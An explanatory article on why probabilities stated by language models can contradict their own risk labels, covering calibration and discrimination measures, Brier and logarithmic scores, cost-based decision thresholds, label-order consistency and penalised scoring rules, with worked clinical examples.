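# Why probabilities reported by language models can contradict the models' own risk labels

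## Probabilities, labels and calibration

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can also sort cases. A hospital or a lender gives it the description of a patient or an applicant and asks for a category, a probability, or both. Suppose that a model reads the notes of a patient with chest pain, labels the patient "high risk" and states a 30% chance of a heart attack within a month. The label and the probability can be consistent even though the heart attack will probably not happen, because doctors act on risks well below 50% and a cardiologist might call 30% very high. To judge whether they agree, one has to know what the 30% measures, how to tell whether it is accurate, and where the cutoff between the labels is.

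### Stated, token and sampled probabilities

The 30% in the example is a stated probability, meaning that the model wrote "30%" as text in its answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced the older name, "verbalized probability". Dixon (2026) notes in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that such a number may partly reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

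A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the prompt asks for yes or no, the token probability of "Yes" is the probability of "Yes" at the first step of the answer, divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at that step. For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.54 and "No" has 0.06, with the rest on other tokens, the token probability of "Yes" is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90.

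Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin in *Express Your Doubts* to explain why this 0.90 should not be read as the chance that the event occurs. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written text will produce the word "heads" as often as writers do, which may not be 60% of the time because writers may simply favour the word. A model trained to be right as often as possible should give "heads" a probability of 1, not 0.60, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time and any mixture of guesses is right less often. Wagner and Abend conclude that asking for an explicit number is the sounder method in principle, but this does not show whether the numbers models actually write are accurate.

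A second difficulty is that rewording a prompt can change which phrase a model finds most likely, even when the phrases have the same meaning. In Dixon's clinical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, though both mean the same thing for the patient. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The total is 0.60 in both cases, but this is the probability that the model uses one of these phrases. A calibration step in Dixon's example converts it into a 0.51 probability that the patient's state is urgent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) adds that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it and need not be the probability that the answer is correct.

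The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with randomness switched on, and count the answers. If seven answers in ten are "high risk", the sampled probability of that label is 0.7. Where a provider hides the token probabilities, sampling can approximate them. However, ten samples allow only eleven possible values, and if the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14. A high share shows only that the model gives the label consistently. If the threshold for "high risk" is below 30%, a model could label the chest-pain patient "high risk" and state a 30% risk in all of a hundred runs without contradicting itself.

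### Confidence in a label and probability of an event

Many prompts ask for an answer together with the model's confidence in it. For yes-or-no questions, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, separate this confidence, c, from the probability of the positive class, p (here, the probability of a heart attack). The conversion is:

p = c if the label is positive; p = 1 − c if the label is negative.

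A "no" with confidence 0.95 therefore implies a heart attack probability of 0.05, and a "yes" with confidence 0.55 implies a probability of 0.55. An evaluator who ranks patients by the unconverted confidences puts the "no" patient above the "yes" patient and wrongly attributes the ordering error to the model.

The formula works only for two labels that cover all the possibilities. If the labels are low, medium and high, a confidence of 0.6 in "low" leaves 0.4 for the other two, and the answer doesn't show how to divide it. The labels must also name the outcome itself. "High risk" doesn't, because a high-risk patient may stay well. A model can be 95% confident that "high risk" is the right category whether the risk is 15% or 80%. So the 30% in the opening case could be the chance of a heart attack or the chance that the label is right, and readers can tell which only from the wording of the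 prompt.

Converting an answer and its confidence to a probability can reveal a conflict. A "no" with a confidence of 0.30 converts to p = 0.70, which favours "yes", the answer the model rejected. Labels and probabilities can also conflict across two cases, when the case with the lower risk label has the higher probability (an inverted pair).

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). Calibration describes groups of cases. A single patient either has a heart attack or does not, and no hospital record can show whether that patient's risk was 20% or 30%.

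To illustrate the usual measures, suppose that a model gives five patients a 10% risk of a heart attack and another five a 70% risk. One patient in the first group has a heart attack, as do three in the second. The observed frequencies are 20% and 60%, so the model's estimates are ten percentage points too low for the first group and ten too high for the second.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such gaps into one figure. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size. In the notation of *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), slightly simplified:

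ECE = Σ (m_b / m) · |o_b − p_b|

Here m_b is the number of cases in bin b, m is the total number of cases, o_b is the share of cases in the bin where the event occurred, and p_b is the bin's average stated probability. For the ten patients, with one bin per group, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Much of the machine-learning literature uses a variant, described by Pavlovic, that compares confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy. The confident "no" goes into the bin for 0.95 in that variant but into the bin for 0.05 in the formula above, so the two ECE values can differ.

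The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the evaluator puts all ten patients into a single bin, the average stated probability and the share of heart attacks are both 40%, so the ECE is zero, although the model is wrong about both groups. Very narrow bins can show error where there is none. A bin with two patients can only have a frequency of 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a perfect 20% forecast will appear wrong. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the binned estimate as biased and says it tends to overstate the true calibration error.

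Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the scores rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUC is the share of patient pairs, one with the event and one without, in which the patient with the event has the higher probability (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Ties count as half. The ten patients yield 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, of which 12 are in the right order, 2 in the wrong order and 10 tied, so AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

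AUC depends only on the order in which the probabilities rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, even though every patient would then look safe. A less extreme example from practice is ADNEX, a statistical model (not a language model) that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

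A forecast can also be calibrated without ranking patients by risk. A forecaster who gives all ten patients 40%, the base rate, has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) warn against treating a low ECE as a sign of informative scores, using the example of a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

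### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened, and a poorly chosen rule rewards misreporting. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose reward is the probability she gave to the actual weather. Her average reward is 0.54 if she reports her beliefs honestly, but 0.70 if she announces a 100% chance of sun.

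A rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the standard definition. The best-known strictly proper rule goes back to a weather forecasting paper, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and an evaluator averages this over the cases. (Neyman's version sums over all the outcomes, which doubles the figure when there are two.) If the true probability is q, the expected score is

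q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the square is zero only at p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. Stating 40% when the true probability is 30% worsens the score by 0.01 on average, and so does stating 20%.

The logarithmic score, written as a loss, is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes forecasts near zero far more heavily when the event occurs. The loss is 4.6 after a forecast of 1%, 6.9 after 0.1% and infinite after 0%, whereas the Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1. This difference can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, considers an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and a forecast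 of 25% has 0.1125, so the 0% forecast ranks better, even though its expected logarithmic loss is infinite.

For the ten patients, with different pairs of forecasts for the two groups, the measures come out as follows.

| Forecasts for the two groups | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 70% | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.210 | 0.620 |
| 20% and 60% (the observed frequencies) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
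| 40% and 40% (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.1% and 0.7% (the first row divided by 100) | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.396 | 2.181 |

Both proper scores separate all four rows, but neither ECE nor AUC does. In a standard decomposition, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, the Brier score equals reliability (the squared calibration gaps) minus resolution (how far the groups' event rates spread around the base rate) plus uncertainty (the score of the base-rate forecast). For the first row, this gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. The base-rate forecast has perfect reliability and no resolution.

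The Brier score is easy to misread because it mixes these ingredients, and Hoessly's commentary describes five common mistakes. One is to assume that a perfect model scores zero. If true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows them all exactly still scores about 0.167, and a score of zero would suggest an error in the data. A related mistake is to compare scores across datasets. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts of osteoporosis that were all ten percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking had a worse median score of 0.168. This happened because osteoporosis was rarer in the data than smoking, and low scores are easier to get for rare events.

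A low Brier score does not establish calibration either. Hoessly added ten points to every forecast in one simulation and, in another, moved each forecast up or down ten points at random. The median Brier score was 0.176 both times, although only the first set of forecasts was too high on average. The other two mistakes concern the score of the base-rate forecast, which gives every case the base rate b and scores b − b². An excellent model may score close to this if the true risks all lie near the base rate, and it can score worse by chance. In simulated samples of 300 cases with risks between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse about 6% of the time. The Brier score is safe only for comparing forecasts on the same, reasonably large set of cases. It also does not depend on the label next to the number, and some penalised scores are designed to correct this.

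### What a calibrated score would allow

With calibrated probabilities, a user can choose a threshold for acting based on how harmful each kind of error is. In Van Calster and colleagues' example of ovarian surgery, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one justified by a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable for that decision. Correct ranking is not enough to apply such a threshold, because dividing every probability by 100 would preserve the ranking but leave no patient above 10%. Errors near the threshold matter most, and they can make using a model worse than treating everyone or no one.

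Calibrated probabilities also mean the same thing across different sets of cases. Events are three times as common among patients given a 30% risk as among those given a 10% risk, whichever wards they are on, but "high risk" may mean something different in a cardiac unit than in a general practice.

A hospital can also add up probabilities across patients to plan for demand. Two hundred patients at 30% should produce about 60 heart attacks. Probabilities also help with decisions about individual patients. Suppose that sending home a patient who then has a heart attack does nine units of harm, and admitting a patient who did not need it does one. Discharging someone at 30% then does 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units of harm on average, and admitting them does 0.7. These harms put the threshold for admission at 10%, so the label "high risk" suits the patient in the opening case. If the harms put the threshold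 at 40%, the same label would conflict with the 30% estimate.

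## When a probability contradicts the same model's label

### The threshold that the costs imply

The 10% threshold for admitting the chest-pain patient follows from a general formula. Call it a false alarm when a patient with the label "high" stays well, and a miss when a patient with the label "low" has the heart attack. Suppose that a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M and a correct label costs nothing. If the probability of a heart attack is p, the label "high" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and the label "low" an expected cost of pM. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives for any set of classes, is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. "High" is then the better label when

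(1 − p)F < pM, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

The fraction F/(F + M) is the decision threshold, t. For the chest-pain patient, a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so t is 0.10. If the two were equally harmful, t would be 0.50. At a probability of 30%, "high" is the better label when a miss is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 0.33, and 30% is just below it.

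The same formula appears in medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, retrace how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here B corresponds to M, and H to F.

Cutoffs for risk labels differ between conditions because the consequences of a decision differ. The 2026 American guideline on blood lipids calls a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease "high" from 10% upwards, whereas many guidelines on blood clots use the word only for a five-year recurrence risk above 30%. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) sorted doctors' probability estimates using cutoffs that class a 45% chance of appendicitis as low and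 a 45% chance of strep throat as high. An evaluator therefore cannot infer anything about the labels and numbers for one question from those for another.

If the prompt states the losses from wrong labels, an evaluator can find a contradiction in a single case. Own-belief regret measures its size as the extra expected loss from the chosen label compared with the best one, calculated from the model's own probability. Most prompts that ask for a risk label don't state these losses, so the evaluator has to compare cases.

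### Inverted pairs

At any probability strictly between 0 and 1, either label can be the better choice, depending on the relative harm of the two possible errors. Unless those harms are specified, showing a contradiction takes at least two cases. In the following invented example, a model labels six patients and states a probability for each.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
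| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Risk label | low | low | low | high | high | high |

A single threshold can't have produced all six labels. It would have to be at most 0.30 for D to be "high" at 0.30, and at least 0.35 for C to be "low" at 0.35. Equivalently, D's label makes sense only if a miss is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and C's only if a miss is at most 1.9 times as bad.

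C and D are an inverted pair. There are nine ways to match a "low" patient with a "high" one, and the other eight pairs are in order, so label-order consistency, expressed as a share, is 8/9 or about 0.89. In general,

label-order consistency = 1 − (inverted pairs) / (pairs with different labels).

A value of 1 means that a common threshold exists between the highest probability labeled "low" and the lowest labeled "high". The calculation is the same as for AUC, except that it handles ties differently and uses the model's own labels instead of patient outcomes. An evaluator can therefore run it before knowing any outcomes.

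An inverted pair alone doesn't show which of its four entries is wrong. C's label may be too low or its probability too high, or D's label may be too high or its probability too low. The case descriptions sometimes help. If patient C is worse off than patient D in every respect, a "low" for C and a "high" for D suggest that the labels caused the inversion. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) described cases by yes-or-no factors and paired those in which one case was at least as favourable as the other on every factor. On a seven-step verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", Qwen models rated the more favourable case at least as high in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs. The verbal ratings were therefore out of order in roughly one pair in eight, without any numerical probabilities involved.

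Another measure is the share of labels that the best single threshold reproduces. For the six patients it is 5/6, since any threshold between 0.20 and 0.30 reproduces every label except patient C's. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used this measure in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered models contracts to write Python functions, where a success paid one dollar and a failure cost one. The model had to estimate its chance of success and accept or decline the contract. The best threshold reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions.

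That result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because a model that accepts 95% of its contracts scores at least 0.95 with a threshold of zero, whatever probabilities it states. Counting pairs avoids this problem and also reflects how far out of place a case is. If D's probability were 0.05, D would form inverted pairs with A, B and C, and label-order consistency would fall to 6/9, but the best threshold would still reproduce five of the six labels.

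### Three or more categories

Each additional category needs one more threshold, which can also be derived from costs. Suppose "medium" means ordering a further test that settles the question and costs K whatever the result. "Medium" is better than "low" when K < pM, which means p > K/M. It is better than "high" when K < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − K/F. With M = 9, F = 1 and K = 0.45, patients below 5% are low risk, those between 5% and 55% are medium and those above 55% are high. If the test costs 0.9 or more, "medium" is never better than both other labels, and the single threshold of 10% applies again.

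Doctors also act at different probabilities depending on the condition and the decision. In a survey by De Alencastro and colleagues that used written case descriptions, general practitioners began to test for appendicitis at a true probability of about 52% and to treat it at 69%. For streptococcal throat infection, they began to test at 16% but to treat only at 88%. *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (White, 2026) lists the lipid guideline's categories of ten-year risk as low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more). The guideline uses these cut points for different decisions. According to the American Heart Association, it recommends lipid-lowering drugs from 5% and describes them as reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) explains that the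 target for LDL cholesterol changes at 10%.

The same consistency test applies. An evaluator compares every pair of cases with different labels and counts a pair as inverted if the case in the lower category has the higher probability. If no pair is inverted, some set of ordered cut points reproduces all the labels.

The result depends on how many categories there are. If the model in the invented example had called both C and D "medium", there would be twelve pairs with different labels and no inversions, even though no probability had changed. Two models are therefore comparable only if they choose from the same set of labels. A model that gives every case the same label has no pairs to count, so its label-order consistency is undefined.

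In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) penalized models for leaving labels unused. They gave nine models simulated forecasts, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities, and asked for one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their score counts correctly ordered pairs, with half credit for ties. In one version, the penalty multiplies the score by the square root of the share of phrases used, so a model that uses four phrases in perfect order scores 0.76. The penalty stops a model from scoring well by avoiding distinctions, but a low score can then result from either using few phrases or ordering them wrongly, so it seems better to report the two separately. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96. Since the probabilities were in the prompt, this measures how well a model translates given numbers into words. A model could do that perfectly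 and still state probabilities of its own that conflict with its labels.

### Inversions without a contradiction

An inverted pair can have several harmless causes. One is that the consequences of an error differ between patients. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment is worse when a patient is severely ill, which lowers the threshold for treating. Suppose patient D is so ill that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while for the stable patient C the two are equally bad. D's threshold is then 10% and C's is 50%, and both labels are correct.

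An evaluator who accepts this explanation without limit can excuse any contradiction. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that if costs may depend on every detail of a case, some assignment of costs fits any set of choices. Their conditional-independence and monotonicity tests therefore assume that costs depend only on the action and the outcome. Barkan and colleagues allowed one exception, letting the threshold vary with the money the model had earned so far, because a rational agent's willingness to take risks may change with its wealth. An evaluator of medical labels could similarly look for inversions only among patients of similar severity, if the groups are few and fixed in advance.

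The more direct control is to state in the prompt how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models whether to screen patients for kidney disease and told them that a miss is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for screening at 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. They also posed the same choices as explicit probability thresholds and as bets. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest came closest to the instructed values. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and these models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet.

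There is evidence that stating the penalties for errors sometimes has little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for wrong answers until frequent abstention was the best policy, and several frontier models still almost never abstained. This matters less for label order, because a model that ignores the stated penalties and always uses a 50% threshold produces no inverted pairs and fails only the stricter test against the instructed threshold. If inversions persist after the prompt has fixed the penalties, the model is either varying them against instructions or contradicting its own probabilities, and users can't rely on its labels in either case. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that the role should stay the same within a batch of queries, since answers given as a triage nurse and as an insurer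 need not agree.

The label may also measure something different from the number, because "high risk" in everyday use combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A model may therefore call a 30% chance of a massive heart attack high and a 35% chance of a mild one low. Severity also changes the probability that people attach to a word like "likely", according to work by Weber and Hilton cited in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019). Earlier work described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign the same probability expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true, and that the effect is much larger than in humans.

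The label and the number can cover different time spans too, for instance if the label reflects lifetime risk and the number the next ten years. They can also refer to different events. Djulbegovic and colleagues distinguish the probability that a patient has a disease from the probability of the harm that treatment should prevent, which have different treatment thresholds. As an invented example, suppose that treatment seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of complications, and that a quarter of untreated patients with the disease develop a complication. Treatment is then worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of a complication (0.02/0.8), which corresponds to a 10% chance of the disease. If labels are based on one of these probabilities and numbers on the other, the two may well rank risks differently.

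To rule this out, the prompts for the label and the number should specify the same event over the same period, and the label prompt should define "high" by likelihood alone. It is also best to ask for them in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did. Barkan and colleagues had models write the probability and then the decision on one line, so the model could fit the decision to the number it had just written. When a model can do this, agreement between the number and the label is weaker evidence that they have a common basis.

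The third possibility is random variation. Suppose that repeated answers about C and about D each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one answer about C and one about D then has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a single pair of answers, 0.35 and 0.30, is weak evidence of a real difference. If ten answers for each average 0.35 and 0.30, the standard error of the difference is 0.022. If the long-run averages were equal, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about 1% of the time.

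If the model reasons before answering, each repeat should include new reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from the reasoning, so an evaluator who reuses one piece of reasoning will underestimate the noise. Turning off randomness makes the answers repeatable but does not average out the noise. Evaluators should also ask for each label several times, although some models vary little. In Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase in all ten repetitions of every forecast.

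The 1% figure applies to a pair chosen in advance. A hundred "low" and a hundred "high" cases make 10,000 pairs, and some will be inverted by chance. Simulation can show how many to expect:

1. Give each case its average stated probability, and label the cases with the single threshold that best fits the model's real labels. This imaginary model has no inverted pairs.
2. Add the noise back. Shift each probability by a deviation drawn from that case's repeats, and flip each label as often as it flipped in the repeats. If the real data are averages over ten answers, average ten simulated answers too.
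3. Count the inverted pairs, and repeat the whole procedure a thousand times or so.

If the real count exceeds nearly all the simulated counts, noise alone does not explain it. The pairs are not independent observations, because one misplaced case can invert dozens of them.

Finally, ties can look like contradictions if the evaluator's software breaks them arbitrarily. If the model had stated 0.30 for both C and D, the pair would not be inverted, because a threshold of exactly 0.30 makes both labels equally good for both patients. Models often state round numbers, and rounding to a common grid can turn an inverted pair into a tie but can never turn a tie into an inverted pair. Ties are thus more likely to hide contradictions than to create them. In the extreme case, a model that states 0.30 for everyone has a label-order consistency of 1 under the formula above, but would get 0.5 with half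 credit for ties, as in AUC. Reporting the share of tied pairs next to the main figure makes such a model easy to spot.

### Calibration and accuracy

Label-order consistency does not measure whether the probabilities or the labels match the outcomes. In each row of the next table, a model labels ten patients "low" and ten "high" and assigns one probability to each group. Accuracy is the share of the twenty patients who were labeled "high" and had the event or were labeled "low" and did not. The figures are invented.

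| "Low" group | "High" group | Label-order consistency | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| states 20%, 2 events | states 60%, 6 events | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| states 40%, 2 events | states 90%, 6 events | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| states 20%, 6 events | states 60%, 2 events | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| states 60%, 6 events | states 20%, 2 events | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| states 60%, 2 events | states 20%, 6 events | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

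The fourth model is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns every label to the wrong group. The fifth model's labels are as accurate as the first model's, but its probabilities contradict all of them. Even perfect labels do not guarantee consistency. If D, E and F in the earlier example had heart attacks and A, B and C did not, all six labels would be right, but C and D would still be an inverted pair. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function does not remove an inversion either, because it preserves the order of the probabilities.

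The models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment resemble the second row. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model would fail half of them, yet every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%, even after it saw its own failures. The models' decisions closely followed these estimates and were poor because the estimates were too high. Andrews makes the general point that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while holding terrible beliefs.

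People, at least, can also make good decisions while giving poor probability estimates. In De Alencastro and colleagues' survey, only 29% of the doctors' estimates for appendicitis fell in the correct range, and 61% were too low. But their decisions agreed well with those recommended for the true probability, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). De Alencastro and colleagues infer that the doctors relied on clinical judgment and on factors other than the probability of disease.

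## Scoring rules that also penalise a wrong label

The Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the label next to a probability, but users often act on that label, so several researchers have added a penalty for a wrong label. The penalty can be designed so that honest probabilities still get the best expected score. However, the best-known versions derive the label from the probabilities, so they cannot detect when a model's own label contradicts its probabilities.

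### Wrong forecasts that beat right ones

Each forecast below divides the probability among three classes. The Brier score here is the version that sums the squared errors over all three.

| Forecast | True class | Top class | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49, 0) | 2 | wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | right | 0.653 | 1.079 |

The first forecast gives the wrong class the highest probability, yet it scores better under both rules. Its Brier score is better because it excludes the third class and gives the true class nearly half of the probability.

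*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) uses an example with the same numbers to argue that such rules can select the wrong model. It calls a scoring rule superior if every forecast whose top class is right scores better than every forecast whose top class is wrong. Neither the logarithmic loss nor the Brier score is superior when there are more than two classes. The logarithmic loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so it favours the wrong forecast whenever that forecast gave the true class more probability. In a simulation of such pairs, the Brier score favoured the wrong forecast about 37% of the time.

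Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the score. If both forecasts in the table are calibrated, forecasts like the first give the correct class the highest probability 51% of the time, and forecasts like the second do so only 34% of the time. In that case, the second forecast was right mostly by luck, and a user would do better over time relying on the source of the first.

### The penalised scores

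Ahmadian and colleagues add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong. For c classes, their Penalised Brier Score (PBS) and Penalised Logarithmic Loss (PLL) are:

PBS = Brier score + (c − 1)/c if the top class is wrong
PLL = logarithmic loss + ln c if the top class is wrong

With three classes, the penalty is 0.667 under PBS and 1.099 under PLL. The wrong forecast in the table now scores 1.187 under PBS and 1.812 under PLL, while the right forecast still scores 0.653 and 1.079.

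Each penalty equals the worst score that a right forecast can get. For the Brier score, let t be the probability of the true class. If the forecast is right, no other class has a probability above t, so the squares of the other probabilities add up to at most t(1 − t). The Brier score is then at most (1 − t)² + t(1 − t) = 1 − t. Since t is the highest of c probabilities, it is at least 1/c, so the score never exceeds 1 − 1/c = (c − 1)/c. The logarithmic loss of a right forecast is at most ln c, also because t is at least 1/c.

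Superiority applies to single forecasts, not to averages. Suppose model X makes nearly even forecasts, such as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), in all ten cases and gets six right. Model Y gets five right with complete certainty, and in the other five it gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Y's average PBS is 0.59 and X's is 0.93, so the less accurate model has the better score. To compare the models' accuracy, an evaluator still has to count the correct labels.

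### Honest reports and ties

The penalty does not reward dishonest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that the classes have probabilities q_1, …, q_c and reports p_1, …, p_c, with class k on top. If λ is the size of the penalty, the expected penalised Brier score is

Σ (p_j − q_j)² + 1 − Σ q_j² + λ(1 − q_k).

The first sum is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The middle part does not depend on the report. The last part is smallest when k is a most likely class, and an honest report gives such a class the highest probability. An honest report therefore minimises both parts that the forecaster controls, and no other report does, so the penalised score is strictly proper for every λ ≥ 0. The same argument works for the logarithmic loss.

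*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) gives this general argument to replace a faulty step in the 2024 proof. The original theorem is still true, but its proof wrongly assumed that an honest forecaster receives no penalty on average. For example, a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has the wrong top class half the time and receives an average penalty of 0.333 under PBS.

The proof requires a tie-breaking rule that always picks exactly one top class. The code released with the 2024 paper counts a tie as right if the true class is among the tied ones, so the forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is never counted as wrong. A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) therefore gets a better (lower) expected PBS by reporting the even forecast, which scores 0.667, than by reporting that belief, which scores 0.953.

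Counting every tie as wrong creates the opposite problem. A forecaster who believes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would receive the full penalty every time for reporting those probabilities, but could avoid it 40% of the time by very slightly raising the probability of one of the tied classes. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the classes, for instance in favour of the one listed first, solves this. Ahmadian points out that trained networks with real-valued outputs almost never produce exact ties. Language models that state round numbers can easily produce them, so their evaluators should fix the order in advance.

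### The smallest sufficient penalty

The published penalty is larger than superiority requires, because even the best wrong forecast has a Brier score well above zero. Let t again be the probability of the true class. If the top class is wrong, some other class has a probability of at least t, and the Brier score is at least

(1 − t)² + t² = ½ + 2(t − ½)².

This is never below ½, and it reaches ½ when the true class and one wrong class have 50% each. Right forecasts score at most (c − 1)/c and wrong ones at least ½, so the penalty only has to cover the difference:

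smallest penalty = (c − 1)/c − 1/2 = (c − 2)/(2c).

| Classes | Smallest penalty | Published penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 2.11 |

If ties are broken by a fixed order, the penalty has to be slightly above the value in the second column, because at exactly that value an even forecast that happens to be right scores the same as a wrong forecast that gives two classes 50% each. For the logarithmic loss, Ahmadian derives a smallest penalty of ln(c/2), whereas the published value is ln c.

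With two classes, the smallest penalty is zero, because the ordinary Brier score is below ½ when the true class has more than half of the probability and above ½ when it has less. Only 50–50 forecasts score the same whether they are right or wrong. Yes-or-no questions therefore don't have the defect that led to the penalised rules, as long as the label is the more probable answer.

A larger penalty gives more weight to counting errors and less to the quality of the probabilities. Some inconclusive evidence suggests that this improves the accuracy of the selected model. Ahmadian and colleagues trained neural networks on nine sets of sensor and environmental data and used each score to decide which saved version of a network to keep or when to stop training. They measured label accuracy by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. In all 18 comparisons, the penalised Brier score (PBS)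 selected networks with a higher average macro-F1 than the Brier score did, by 0.03 to 7.1 percentage points.

According to Ahmadian, however, the released code averaged the squared errors over the classes without reducing the penalty to match, although the pseudocode in the 2024 paper does reduce it. This multiplied the intended penalty by the number of classes, so with 13 classes it was 12 instead of 0.92. With a penalty that large, the score ranks models almost entirely by how many labels they get wrong.

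Ahmadian then compared penalties of different sizes on two sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten classes each. Each set had four training conditions, such as fewer images or deliberately wrong labels, with five training runs per condition. The penalty affected only the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. In the four conditions with enough errors for that choice to matter, average macro-F1 rose from 0.633 without a penalty to 0.640 with the smallest sufficient penalty and 0.648 with the published one. But calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.194 to 0.208 and 0.225.

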